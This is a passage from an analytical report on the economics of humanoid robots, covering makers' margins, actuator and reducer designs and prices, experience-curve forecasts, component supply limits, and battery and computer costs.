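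The rest of the industry looks similar. Counterpoint estimates, as cited by 凤凰网, that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data production. About 13% went to manufacturing and about 5% to warehouses and logistics. Many of the industrial orders are trials, and analysts cited in 环球网's *宇树科技冲A前夕* (2026) describe current orders as mostly purchases for validation.

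These buyers pay from research, publicity or investment budgets, and they do not have to compare the robot with a worker's wage. Their demand has been strong enough to multiply output more than tenfold in a year, the kind of growth that lowers costs along an experience curve, but that demand could fade. Unitree warns investors that cooling demand for rented robots could set off price competition among makers. Such competition among sellers of stage robots would lower the average price without reducing the cost of building a warehouse robot.

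A robot built for shows has to be agile and survive falls, but it doesn't need good hands or a battery that lasts a shift. Savings on joints and frames will carry over to working robots, but the accounts reflect almost no experience of building the hands and long-lasting batteries that physical work requires.

### UBTECH, AgiBot, Tesla, Figure and 1X

Unitree's prospectus also compares its figures with those of competitors that publish accounts. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and humanoids brought in 41.1% of its revenue of 2 billion yuan. That is about 760,000 yuan per robot, more than four times Unitree's average. The revenue may include software, installation or smaller humanoids, so the price of a bare machine is probably lower. If UBTECH's company-wide margin applied to its humanoids, each would cost the company about 475,000 yuan, nearly eight times Unitree's cost. Size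 explains some of the gap, since UBTECH's figure is for full-size machines and most of Unitree's humanoids are the smaller G1.

| Company | Main products | Gross margin, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Quadrupeds, humanoids | 44.75% | 57.22% | 60.44% |
| Deep Robotics (云深处) | Quadrupeds | 33.48% | 38.76% | 52.83% |
| Dobot (越疆) | Collaborative arms | 48.47% | 47.95% | 46.49% |
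| Leju (乐聚智能) | Humanoids | 50.45% | 44.30% | 40.78% |
| UBTECH | Humanoids, education and logistics robots | 31.53% | 28.65% | 37.67% |

These margins cover all of each company's products. Both quadruped makers' margins rose as volume grew. Leju's margin fell while it moved from small educational humanoids to full-size ones. UBTECH, Dobot and Leju all lost money in 2025 after research and selling expenses, so their prices did not cover their full costs, even though UBTECH's prices were far above Unitree's.

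AgiBot, a Shanghai company, has overtaken Unitree in shipments. Counterpoint estimates that it shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and its co-founder Peng Zhihui has put revenue for the same period at nearly 2 billion yuan. The average price was therefore at most about 206,000 yuan, and lower if some of the revenue came from anything other than humanoids. Production cost can't be estimated from revenue alone.

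Tesla has published a production target for its Optimus robot but not a cost. Optimus Gen-3 is in small-batch trial production, with a planned capacity of 1 million robots a year, according to 环球网. A million robots would be about 7.5 doublings beyond Unitree's total at the end of 2025. At Unitree's learning rate of 6.9%, that would cut Unitree's unit cost by about 41%, to roughly 36,000 yuan. But Tesla may not produce at full capacity, and, as with ARK's forecast for robot arms, sales can fall far short of what a low price would suggest. Tesla's costs would also fall from its own starting point, which it has not disclosed.

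1X and the American humanoid maker Figure are private and publish no accounts. 1X lists NEO at $20,000, but no public information shows whether that is above or below the cost of building it. A company that wants robots in homes to collect training data has a reason to sell at a loss, whereas Unitree had a reason to charge a high price, 593,400 yuan, when it had only five robots to sell.

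## Actuators, the largest part of a humanoid's cost

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's cost of sales in 2025, so the cost of building a humanoid depends mostly on the price of its parts. Actuators, which move the joints, are usually the most expensive group of parts. They contain precision components that few companies make in large numbers.

### What the parts cost

A bill of materials lists a product's parts and the cost of each. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the typical bill for a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost, sensors for 10% to 20%, computers for 10% to 15%, and the frame and the battery for 5% to 10% each.

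The total varies so much partly because humanoid designs differ. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) estimates that the parts for one design would cost about $35,000 at the end of 2025 if most came from China. That design has 16 rotary and 14 linear actuators, hands with six independent movements (degrees of freedom), a depth camera and a laser scanner.

*The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) added up component prices for a cheap, a medium and an expensive humanoid. It used the prices a European buyer would pay for small orders of off-the-shelf parts, and left out assembly, software and any savings from scale. Cheap motors and reducers were good enough for a demonstration robot but not for real work, and actuation hardware from leading suppliers cost up to ten times as much. A learning rate measured on demonstration robots may therefore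 be a poor guide to the cost of the actuators that a working robot needs.

The actuators' share of the cost also depends on the hands. *BOM Costs*, a page by the British robot maker Humanoid, cites Interact Analysis for the shares in the table. The 2035 figures come from *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger.

| Estimate | Kind of robot | Actuators' share of parts cost |
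|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Typical humanoid now | 40–60%, usually including hands |
| Interact Analysis | Simple, without dexterous hands | More than 50% |
| Interact Analysis | High specification | More than 30% |
| Roland Berger, for 2035 | Full-size, $11,000 of parts | 36%, plus 13% for hands |
| Roland Berger, for 2035 | Entry-level, $3,900 of parts | 32%, plus 9% for hands |

Unitree's unit cost of about $8,900 in 2025 is less than a third of the low end of McKinsey's range, partly because most of its humanoids are small, lack working hands and use joint modules the company makes itself.

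### How an actuator works

An actuator's controller compares the joint's position with its target and adjusts the motor's current, often a thousand or more times a second. Some actuators also measure turning force, or torque.

How much speed the reducer trades for torque depends on its ratio N, the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint:

joint torque = motor torque × N × efficiency

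joint speed = motor speed / N

If a motor produces 2 newton-metres at 3,000 revolutions per minute, a gearbox with a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 75% gives the joint 150 newton-metres at 30 revolutions per minute. A gearbox with a ratio of 10 and an efficiency of 95% gives it 19 newton-metres at 300 revolutions per minute.

A high gear ratio makes a robot's legs more vulnerable to impacts. When a foot hits the floor, the impact pushes back through the reducer and has to spin the motor. At the joint, the rotor's inertia is multiplied by the square of the gear ratio, which is 10,000 at a ratio of 100 and 100 at a ratio of 10. The gears of a highly geared joint therefore bear much of the impact. Many designers instead combine a large motor with a low ratio, which is called quasi-direct drive. This copes better with impacts but needs more copper and magnets to produce the same torque.

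### The main designs

A **strain wave reducer**, or harmonic drive, has a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the cup's teeth into a rigid ring with two more teeth than the cup. Each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, so a cup with 200 teeth gives a ratio of 100 in a single light, compact stage with almost no play. The cup bends twice on every turn of the motor and eventually wears out, especially under heavy loads.

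In a **cycloidal reducer**, an off-centre shaft makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of pins. A disc with 29 lobes inside 30 pins rotates backward by one lobe per turn of the shaft, for a reduction ratio of 29. The reducer resists shocks well, but it is expensive to make and vibrates at high speed.

A **planetary reducer** has a central "sun" gear that turns several planet gears inside a toothed ring. The ratio is 1 plus the ring's teeth divided by the sun's, so an 80-tooth ring and a 20-tooth sun give a ratio of 5. Planetary reducers are efficient and strong, but have more play than the other two. High ratios require several stages in a row.

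A **planetary roller screw** produces straight-line motion, like a muscle. The motor turns a screw surrounded by threaded rollers, which push a rod in or out. If each turn moves the rod 5 millimetres and the screw is 85% efficient, the 2 newton-metre motor pushes with about 2,100 newtons, enough to lift about 220 kg.

| Design | Typical use in a humanoid | Main drawback | Makers include |
|---|---|---|---|
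| Strain wave | Elbows, wrists, fingers, some hips | Wear, limited torque, cost | Harmonic Drive, Leaderdrive, Laifual |
| Cycloidal | Hips, knees, ankles, torso | Cost, vibration | Nabtesco, Onvio, Bonsystems |
| Planetary | Shoulders, hips, fast joints | Play between the gears | Wittenstein, Neugart, Schaeffler |
| Planetary roller screw | Arms, knees, ankles | Few suppliers, slow to make | SKF, some Asian specialists |
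| Large motor with low gearing | High-torque joints | Heavier motor, more magnets | Often the robot maker itself |

Designers have not settled on one of these. Bank of America Institute expects some companies to replace strain wave reducers in the legs with planetary ones, which are cheaper and tougher, and to use ball screws instead of roller screws. Roland Berger sees a shift towards cycloidal reducers and flat axial flux motors, which it thinks need another one to three years to mature.

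### Prices since Chinese suppliers entered

Strain wave reducers have the clearest price record, because two Chinese makers publish accounts. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems long had a near-monopoly, until Leaderdrive, of Suzhou, broke it. According to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*, Leaderdrive now has about 15% of the world market. Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade publisher, puts Harmonic Drive Systems' share at 50% and the Chinese makers' cost advantage at 30% to 70%.

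Laifual, a rival in Shaoxing, cut its average price from about 795 yuan in 2023 to 571 yuan (about $80) in 2025. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* reports that the company did this to win market share. Its unit cost fell from about 563 to 433 yuan over the same period, which accounts for a little over half of the price cut. The rest came from a thinner margin.

In the first half of 2026 Laifual's unit cost was 351 yuan, 27% less than a year earlier, partly because it sold more small reducers. Small models rose from 5.1% to 10.6% of its shipments, but even if they had cost nothing to make, this shift would have lowered the average cost by only about 6%. The rest of the fall must come from other changes, such as larger volumes and better production methods. One new gear-cutting method takes less than 15 minutes to cut a core part that used to take two to three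 hours.

Laifual's learning rate depends on how many reducers it had sold before 2023, which its accounts do not cover. Its unit cost fell by 11% per doubling between 2023 and 2025 if it had sold none before then, and by 22% if it had sold 300,000.

Leaderdrive has given up less margin. It told the Shanghai exchange that its revenue grew by 47% in 2025 while its gross margin fell by 0.63 percentage points to 36.91% (绿的谐波, 2026). Laifual's margin on reducers was about 25%.

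Suppliers of roller screws and cycloidal reducers rarely publish prices. Bezold and colleagues put motors, reducers and screws in the same cost class, one below dexterous hands. Complete actuators are easier to compare, though the three figures below are for very different products.

| Evidence | Cost or price per actuator |
|---|---|
| Unitree's average humanoid in 2025, if 25 actuators made up half its cost | About $180 |
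| Bank of America Institute's $35,000 design, at McKinsey's 40–60% share for 30 actuators | $470–700 |
| Laifual's average selling price for a joint module in 2025 | About $1,000 |

Laifual's joint module sells for about twelve times as much as its average reducer. The modules may contain larger reducers than average, but the gap suggests that making actuators cheap will require cheaper motors, bearings, sensors, electronics and assembly as well as cheaper reducers.

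### Hands with many joints

A human hand has 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Robot makers' designs range from 6 to 42, and Bank of America Institute estimates that a hand with six can perform 60% to 70% of a human hand's functions. But Bezold and colleagues found that the most sophisticated hands, with about 24 degrees of freedom, cost more than $70,000, nearly eight times what Unitree spends on a whole humanoid. That is a market price for a product that few people buy, so such a hand probably costs much less to make.

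Robots with more joints need more actuators. McKinsey counts 28 in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands. Denain and Rivière estimate roughly 50 per hand, which would bring the total to 128 instead of 78. Even at $50 each, 50 finger actuators would add $2,500 to the cost of a robot.

Hands also wear out, and Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. It expects hands to cost about $1,400 per full-size robot in 2035. If they still needed replacing every year, a robot would need about $7,000 worth of hands over a five-year life, more than the $4,000 Roland Berger expects its body actuators to cost.

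### Magnets and export controls

Compact motors get their torque from permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. According to McKinsey, China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing and refining capacity. In April 2025, Bank of America Institute did not expect magnets to become a bottleneck in the near term. A year later, McKinsey wrote that changes to export licensing had already made supply volatile, and that Elon Musk had said magnet shortages affected Optimus production. Robots with large motors and low gearing are the most exposed to supply problems, because they need more magnet material for the same torque.

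Trade rules can also raise the price of finished components. Roland Berger estimates that American technology supply-chain rules and export controls force buyers to pay two to three times as much for critical parts. If actuators become 15% cheaper with each doubling of production, it takes more than four doublings to offset a price twice as high and almost seven to offset one three times as high. A forecast based on Chinese prices, like Bank of America Institute's, may therefore be far too low for a robot that cannot contain Chinese parts.

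### Forecasting each part separately

Since motors, frames and computers become cheaper at different rates, a forecaster can give each part its own experience curve and add up the results. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) does this for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

They divided the cost of an electrolyser plant into the stack, where the reaction happens; supporting equipment such as compressors and tanks; and engineering and construction. Because stacks are made in factories, they assumed a learning rate of 20% for them, with a range of 15% to 25%. For the other two parts, which make up most of the cost, they assumed 10%. These rates are informed guesses based on other technologies, because electrolysers have too short a record.

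The same method works for a robot. Suppose that a humanoid costs $25,000, made up of:

- $12,500 of actuators, which become 15% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production
- $10,000 of structure and assembly, which becomes 10% cheaper
- $2,500 of bought-in parts, whose price does not change

After n doublings, the cost is:

C(n) = 12,500 × 0.85ⁿ + 10,000 × 0.90ⁿ + 2,500

| Doublings | Actuators | Structure and assembly | Bought-in parts | Total | Fall at the latest doubling |
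|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12,500 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 | |
| 1 | $10,625 | $9,000 | $2,500 | $22,125 | 11.5% |
| 3 | $7,677 | $7,290 | $2,500 | $17,467 | 11.0% |
| 7 | $4,007 | $4,783 | $2,500 | $11,290 | 9.9% |
| 10 | $2,461 | $3,487 | $2,500 | $8,448 | 8.9% |
| 20 | $484 | $1,216 | $2,500 | $4,200 | 5.0% |

After seven doublings the robot costs about $11,300. A single curve with the often-quoted learning rate of 20% would give about $5,200.

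The overall learning rate at any point is the average of the parts' rates, weighted by their share of the cost. At the start it is 0.5 × 15% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.1 × 0%, or 11.5%. Actuator costs fall fastest, so their share of the total drops from 50% to 35% over seven doublings, while the share of bought-in parts rises from 10% to 22%. The overall rate therefore falls, eventually towards zero.

Over seven doublings, this slowdown matters less than the starting rate. A single curve with a constant 11.5% learning rate gives $10,600, about $700 less than the $11,300 from summing the parts. A 20% rate gives $5,200, and nearly all of the gap between that and $11,300 comes from the higher starting rate. For the whole robot to start at 20%, with the other parts unchanged, actuators would have to become 32% cheaper with each doubling. The slowdown matters more over longer periods, and after twenty doublings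 the 11.5% curve gives about $2,200, roughly half the sum of the parts and less than the bought-in parts alone would cost.

A forecaster can also allow for uncertainty in each part. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertainty about material prices, technical maturity and learning rates to get a range of costs for a fusion plant.

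### Whose experience counts

The example assumes that actuators double whenever humanoids do. Atouife and Jenkins show how much this kind of assumption matters for electrolysers. Manufacturers have installed about 24 gigawatts in total, but only about 1 gigawatt of a newer type that uses a proton exchange membrane. At a 20% learning rate, halving the newer type's stack cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $3 billion of spending on stacks if it has its own curve. If it shares a curve with the older type, it takes about $60 billion, because each doubling requires far more production.

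The same question arises for reducers, because robot arms and other machines already use millions of them a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, and their typical humanoid uses 12. Seven doublings from the roughly 21,000 humanoids built by the end of 2025 would bring the total to 2.7 million, which would need about 32 million strain wave reducers.

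Suppose manufacturers have already made 50 million strain wave reducers, about four years of current output, and demand from other industries stops. Making another 32 million for humanoids would be only 0.7 of a doubling of cumulative production. At a learning rate of 15%, the cost of a reducer would fall by 11%, compared with 68% if humanoid reducers had their own experience curve. If the cost of whole actuators also fell by only 11%, the $25,000 robot would cost about $18,400 after seven doublings of cumulative humanoid production, instead of $11,300.

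Humanoid actuators probably fall between these two cases. Makers already know how to cut strain wave gears, but integrated joint modules in humanoid sizes are new. Switching to another design, such as cycloidal reducers with axial flux motors, would start a partly new experience curve from a smaller base of cumulative production. Separate Chinese and Western supply chains would also split the experience.

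Standardising actuators also lowers their cost. A robot whose 28 joints share four actuator designs equally uses seven of each, instead of one each of 28 designs. For the same number of robots, its maker builds seven times as many of each design. That is 2.8 more doublings of cumulative output, which at a learning rate of 15% makes each actuator about 37% cheaper. McKinsey recommends common joint modules partly for this reason. The saving happens only once, because standardising does not make later doublings come faster.

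Roland Berger estimates that critical parts such as actuators must become 50% to 90% cheaper before humanoids are commercially viable. If actuators follow a separate experience curve with a learning rate of 15%, a 50% cut takes 4.3 doublings of cumulative production, to about 400,000 humanoids, and a 90% cut takes 14.2 doublings, to almost 400 million. If the required cut is close to 90%, makers will need new designs as well as larger orders.

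### A floor based on weight

The price per kilogram of products already made by the million gives a rough idea of how cheap a humanoid could ever become. The table uses round prices and weights for three such products. Roland Berger expects entry-level humanoids to weigh 30 to 40 kg and full-size ones 65 to 80 kg.

| Comparison | Price per kg | 35 kg robot | 70 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine (70 kg, $700) | $10 | $350 | $700 |
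| Car (1,500 kg, $30,000) | $20 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Cordless drill (1.5 kg, $90) | $60 | $2,100 | $4,200 |

Cars and washing machines are made largely of sheet steel and plastic, so a floor based on them is probably too low. A drill is more like an actuator because it has a motor, planetary gears, a battery and a controller, though a robot needs much greater precision. A plausible floor for a full-size humanoid is therefore about $1,400 to $4,200.

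Current prices are far above that. The cheapest Unitree R1 costs about $180 per kilogram, three times as much as the drill. In the worked example, the total would fall to $4,200 only at the twentieth doubling, after factories had built 22 billion humanoids. For any realistic number of robots, the slow-improving parts will keep the price above the limit set by weight.

### How many humanoids the reducer supply allows

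Actuators can also limit how many humanoids factories build. Denain and Rivière divided the world's output of each component by the number in a typical humanoid, which gives the most robots that could be built if no other industry used that component.

| Component | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
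| Strain wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Reducer supply therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the 2025 output. Roller screw supply would allow 1.5 million and servo motor supply about 4.5 million. The actual limit is lower because makers of robot arms and machine tools will keep buying reducers.

The ceiling also depends on the robot's design. If makers could freely swap one kind of reducer for another, the 17 million made each year would supply about 770,000 robots with 22 each. Hands with many joints would lower that number, because Denain and Rivière estimate that they could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. Finger reducers are also so small that existing factories may not be able to make enough of them.

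McKinsey considers strain wave reducers and roller screws the main supply risks, because few companies can make them precisely enough, and thinks cycloidal reducers are easier to scale. Denain and Rivière, however, compare quantities and find that strain wave reducers have the most room for extra demand. Both could be right, since strain wave reducers could be plentiful overall while few suppliers make the version a humanoid needs.

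Supply can grow fairly quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. A surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Laifual is already growing faster than the lower forecast requires. Quamnet reports that Laifual's monthly capacity rose from 39,600 reducers at the end of 2025 to 64,800 in July 2026, a rate that would more than double it in a year. But Laifual makes strain wave reducers, so its expansion does little to increase the supply of the two types that limit humanoid production.

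Machine tools could slow this growth, because roller screws and strain wave reducers need high-precision grinding machines, and Bank of America Institute notes that a few European and Japanese companies dominate that market. Laifual's factories were running at 95% of capacity in mid-2026, with more than 400,000 reducers on order, about six months of output. If orders for humanoids outgrow the supply of reducers, actuator prices could rise for a time even as production costs fall, much as robot arm prices did during the shortages of 2022.

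## Batteries, chips and other parts made mainly for larger industries

The component forecast for a $25,000 robot held the price of bought-in parts constant. The prices of batteries, computers and cameras keep changing, but robot makers buy too few of these parts to affect their prices much. Denain and Rivière estimate that each year the world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of batteries, 7 billion cameras and 31 billion MEMS sensors, the tiny chips that detect motion or pressure.

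A million humanoids with 2.3 kWh batteries would need 2.3 million kWh, or about 0.1% of one year's battery output. A hundred million humanoids, more than 6,000 times the number built in 2025, would need 11.5%. At a learning rate of 20%, those 100 million robots would make batteries about 3% cheaper if battery makers' past production totaled only one year of current output. Actual past production is larger, so the price drop would be smaller.

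### The price of lithium-ion batteries

A battery pack contains many cells, which store the energy, plus a casing, wiring and electronics. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined 25 series of cell prices and costs. They found that the real price per kWh had fallen by about 97% since the first commercial cells in 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by 13% a year, with a learning rate of 20%. When they also counted improvements in energy density, the learning rate was 27%. This measure suits humanoids better, because a robot has to carry its battery.

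Earlier studies had estimated learning rates from 14% to 30%. Ziegler and Trancik extended the price trends in those studies' data and found that cells would reach $75 per kWh, in 2018 dollars, sometime between 2009 and 2027. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* gives an average of $79 for electric-car cells in 2025, or a little over $60 in 2018 dollars. So the price fell below $75 within the projected period, but an 18-year range is too wide to help a buyer much.

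The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed battery pack prices since 2010. McKerracher, who works there, reports that they fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year after inflation. In December 2025, BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) forecast another fall for 2026. Instead the average rose by 5% to $117, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The 5% rise is measured from the 2025 price in 2026 dollars, which is about $111. If the 16% trend had continued, packs would have cost about $94 in 2026, so the actual price was 25% above the trend after one year.

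Prices rose for reasons unrelated to robots. Chinese demand for grid storage outgrew the supply of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, the cheapest common type, while materials became more expensive. By September, battery makers including CATL and EVE Energy were raising their prices for storage cells (Xiao, 2026, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*). China also added to costs by cutting its export tax rebate on batteries from 9% to 6% in April and introducing a 2% consumption tax in September (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*). American tariffs helped to raise the average pack price in North America by 16% to $145, while packs in China cost $88.

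BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, its head of battery research, says in Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that such disturbances rarely change the price trend over five or ten years. An executive at the energy company Envision, interviewed by 陆, estimates that the price of lithium carbonate, a key raw material, has already dropped from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to 80,000. But China will abolish the export rebate in January 2027 and double the consumption tax that September.

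Because these prices depend on other markets, a forecaster should project them by year instead of by the number of robots built. Suppose battery prices fall by 13% a year. If humanoid makers take 3.5 years to double their cumulative production seven times, a $270 pack will cost about $165 by the end. If they take 14 years, it will cost about $38. Under Wright's law, actuators would cost the same in both cases.

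### What a humanoid's battery costs

The G1 has a 0.42 kWh battery, while the Figure 03 has a 2.3 kWh battery, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. An unsigned blog post, *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* (2026), puts the average humanoid's battery at less than 2.5 kWh. An electric car's battery holds 20 to 40 times as much.

Small packs cost more per kWh because the casing and electronics are a larger part of the total. Robot packs also have to deliver a lot of power for their size when the robot lifts something or catches its balance. There is no published average price for robot packs, so the nearest stand-ins are packs for small or specialised vehicles. McKerracher gives $133 per kWh for two- and three-wheelers in 2025, and Kothari gives $207 for buses and commercial vehicles outside China in 2026. The last row of the table is a deliberately high guess for a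 custom pack made in small numbers.

| Price per kWh | 0.42 kWh pack (G1) | Share of Unitree's average unit cost ($8,900) | 2.3 kWh pack (Figure 03) | Share of a $35,000 bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $117 (average of all packs) | $49 | 0.6% | $269 | 0.8% |
| $207 (commercial vehicles) | $87 | 1.0% | $476 | 1.4% |
| $500 (guess for a custom pack) | $211 | 2.4% | $1,150 | 3.3% |

The 2026 price rise added only about $14 to the cost of a 2.3 kWh pack at the average price. Ten more years of 13% annual declines would save about $200.

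McKinsey's estimate of 5% to 10% is much higher. Even with its cheapest bill of materials, $30,000, a 2.3 kWh pack would cost at least $1,500, or about $650 per kWh. Small orders are the most likely reason. Ziegler and Trancik found that academic researchers who bought a few cells paid far more than the industry average. Figure says its latest pack costs 78% less than the previous one. It attributes the lower cost to parts that each do several jobs, and says it also replaced expensive machining with casting, stamping and moulding to reach its target production rate. Most of the saving probably came from such changes, because cell prices could not have fallen nearly that much between two generations of robot. The casing and assembly of a robot's battery therefore have their own experience curve, at a much earlier stage than the one the cells share with other industries.

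### How long a charge lasts

Running time is the battery's capacity divided by the robot's average power draw:

hours = watt-hours / watts

In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) measured a Unitree G1 using 111 watts to stand still. At that rate its 421 watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours. Unitree gives a battery life of about two hours, which implies an average of about 210 watts in use. Sitting the robot on a chair saved only 10 watts, so most of the standing power probably went to the computer and other electronics rather than to holding up its weight. Yanagida and colleagues ran only one 60-second trial in each posture.

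Walking uses more energy than rolling. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 31 kg humanoid that can turn its feet into wheels. At a commanded speed of one metre per second, it drew about 173 watts walking and 111 watts rolling, so the same battery would last over 50% longer on wheels. This is one reason warehouse operators may prefer robots without legs where floors are flat.

Makers' figures for larger robots vary with the work:

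| Robot | Stated running time | Recharging |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 5 hours | Charges at 2 kW |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Swaps its own battery in 3 minutes; a battery takes 1.5 hours to charge |
| Galbot S1 | 8 hours | Swaps its own battery |
| UBTECH Walker S2 | No figure | Swaps its own battery in under 3 minutes |
| Agility Digit v5 | Target of over 20 hours of work a day | Rapid charging |

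The Atlas figures come from Boston Dynamics' specification sheet (2026), and the Walker S2 figures come from *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* (Price, 2025). Galbot's eight hours come from laboratory tests at an average of 60% of full speed (TechRepublic, *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*). Agility's figure is a goal for its next model (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*).

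At five hours per charge, the Figure 03 draws about 460 watts on average. Refilling its battery at 2 kW takes at least 70 minutes, so it can work at most 81% of the time, or 19.5 hours a day. An Atlas doing heavy lifting would work less than 14 hours a day if it waited for its battery to charge, but more than 23 if it swapped batteries. Each Atlas needs only one spare, because a battery charges faster than the robot drains one. A second pack is cheap compared with the value of nine more hours of work a day, though the site also needs a charging station and the robot has to walk back to it every two hours.

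Large batteries are harder to use in homes. According to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, some American safety standards impose stricter requirements on batteries above 1 kWh. A robot drawing 460 watts would run for about two hours on a battery just under that size.

### Wear and replacement

Each charge cycle wears a battery slightly. Nickel-based cells typically fall to about 80% of their capacity after 500 to 1,000 full cycles, while LFP cells often last for 2,000 or more. LFP packs are also cheaper, averaging $81 per kWh in 2025 compared with $128 for nickel-based packs, according to BloombergNEF. But LFP cells store less energy per kilogram, so a robot designer has to choose between a longer running time per charge and a longer-lasting battery.

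A robot that draws 460 watts from a 2.3 kWh pack for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would go through 960 full cycles a year. At that rate, a nickel-based pack would last 6 to 12 months. The table shows the cost of the robot's batteries over five years, including the first pack.

| Price per kWh | 500 cycles (10 packs) | 1,000 cycles (5 packs) | 2,000 cycles (3 packs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $117 | $2,690 | $1,350 | $810 |
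| $207 | $4,760 | $2,380 | $1,430 |
| $500 | $11,500 | $5,750 | $3,450 |

A battery that makes up 1% to 3% of the parts cost of a $35,000 robot could therefore cost as much as a third of that $35,000 over the robot's life. Swapping between two packs does not change the total, because each wears out half as fast. Rapid charging would probably raise it, since heat and high currents shorten a cell's life.

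### What denser cells would change

A bigger battery lengthens the running time, but the robot then has to carry it. Take a hypothetical 60 kg robot that draws 460 watts, of which 11.5 kg is a pack storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a round figure for current packs. It runs for five hours. If its power draw grows in proportion to its weight, an eight-hour shift would require the following:

| Energy per kilogram of pack | Pack weight for 8 hours | Robot's total weight |
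|---|---|---|
| 200 watt-hours | 21 kg | 70 kg |
| 300 watt-hours | 12 kg | 61 kg |
| 400 watt-hours | 9 kg | 57 kg |

With current packs, adding three hours of runtime almost doubles the battery's weight. A pack that stored 50% more energy per kilogram would last a full shift at nearly the same weight as now.

Solid-state cells, the most prominent alternative to current lithium-ion cells, replace the liquid between the electrodes with a solid, which could allow denser electrodes and reduce the risk of fire. The Chinese companies Xpeng, GAC and EngineAI have put solid-state packs in humanoids, according to *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery*. BloombergNEF still lists solid-state cells among the emerging technologies that could lower prices later. GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* describes most alternatives to current lithium-ion cells as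 pre-commercial. One of them could in theory store up to 1,079 watt-hours per kilogram, but it is sensitive to humidity and survives few charging cycles, so a robot working two shifts would need its battery replaced very often.

Robots could affect the price of solid-state cells more than that of ordinary ones. If solid-state packs cost ten times the current average, they would add about $2,400 to the cost of a humanoid with a 2.3 kWh pack and about $63,000 to that of a car with a 60 kWh pack. Humanoid makers could therefore afford them years before car makers could, and their early orders would make up a meaningful share of the small cumulative production at the start of a new experience curve. The market would still be small. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that humanoids will need 74 million kWh of solid-state batteries by 2035, under 4% of the world's current annual battery production.

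### Computers, cameras and other sensors

Based on McKinsey's cost shares, the computer in a robot with $35,000 of parts costs $3,500 to $5,250, compared with $1,750 to $3,500 for the battery. Our World in Data lists computers among the technologies that follow Wright's law, and memory chips have had a learning rate of 38%. Robot makers may not save much as computing gets cheaper, because larger AI models need more of it. Spending the same amount on a faster computer for each new version of a robot improves the robot without lowering its cost.

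Chip prices can also rise. The memory chips in Unitree's robots have become more expensive, probably because AI data centres compete for the same factory capacity. If chip shortages raised the price of the whole computer by 20%, the $35,000 robot would cost $700 to $1,050 more. If doubling humanoid production made the robot's actuators 15% cheaper, that would save about $2,600, and the more expensive computer would cancel 27% to 40% of the saving.

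Cameras are unlikely to cause such trouble, since even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of current output, by Denain and Rivière's estimate. But the joints also contain torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, and current production of these would supply only about 1.25 million humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. Large robot orders would add substantially to the sensor makers' experience, so a forecaster should group these sensors with the actuators.

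## Software and training data as a limit on what robots can do

Every additional robot needs its own actuators and battery, but a company can copy the software that controls it for almost nothing, even if that software was expensive to develop. If development costs $1 billion, it adds $100,000 to the cost of each robot when the company sells 10,000, and $1,000 when it sells a million. Each doubling of total sales halves the development cost per robot, which looks like a learning rate of 50% even though it comes only from dividing a fixed cost among more robots.

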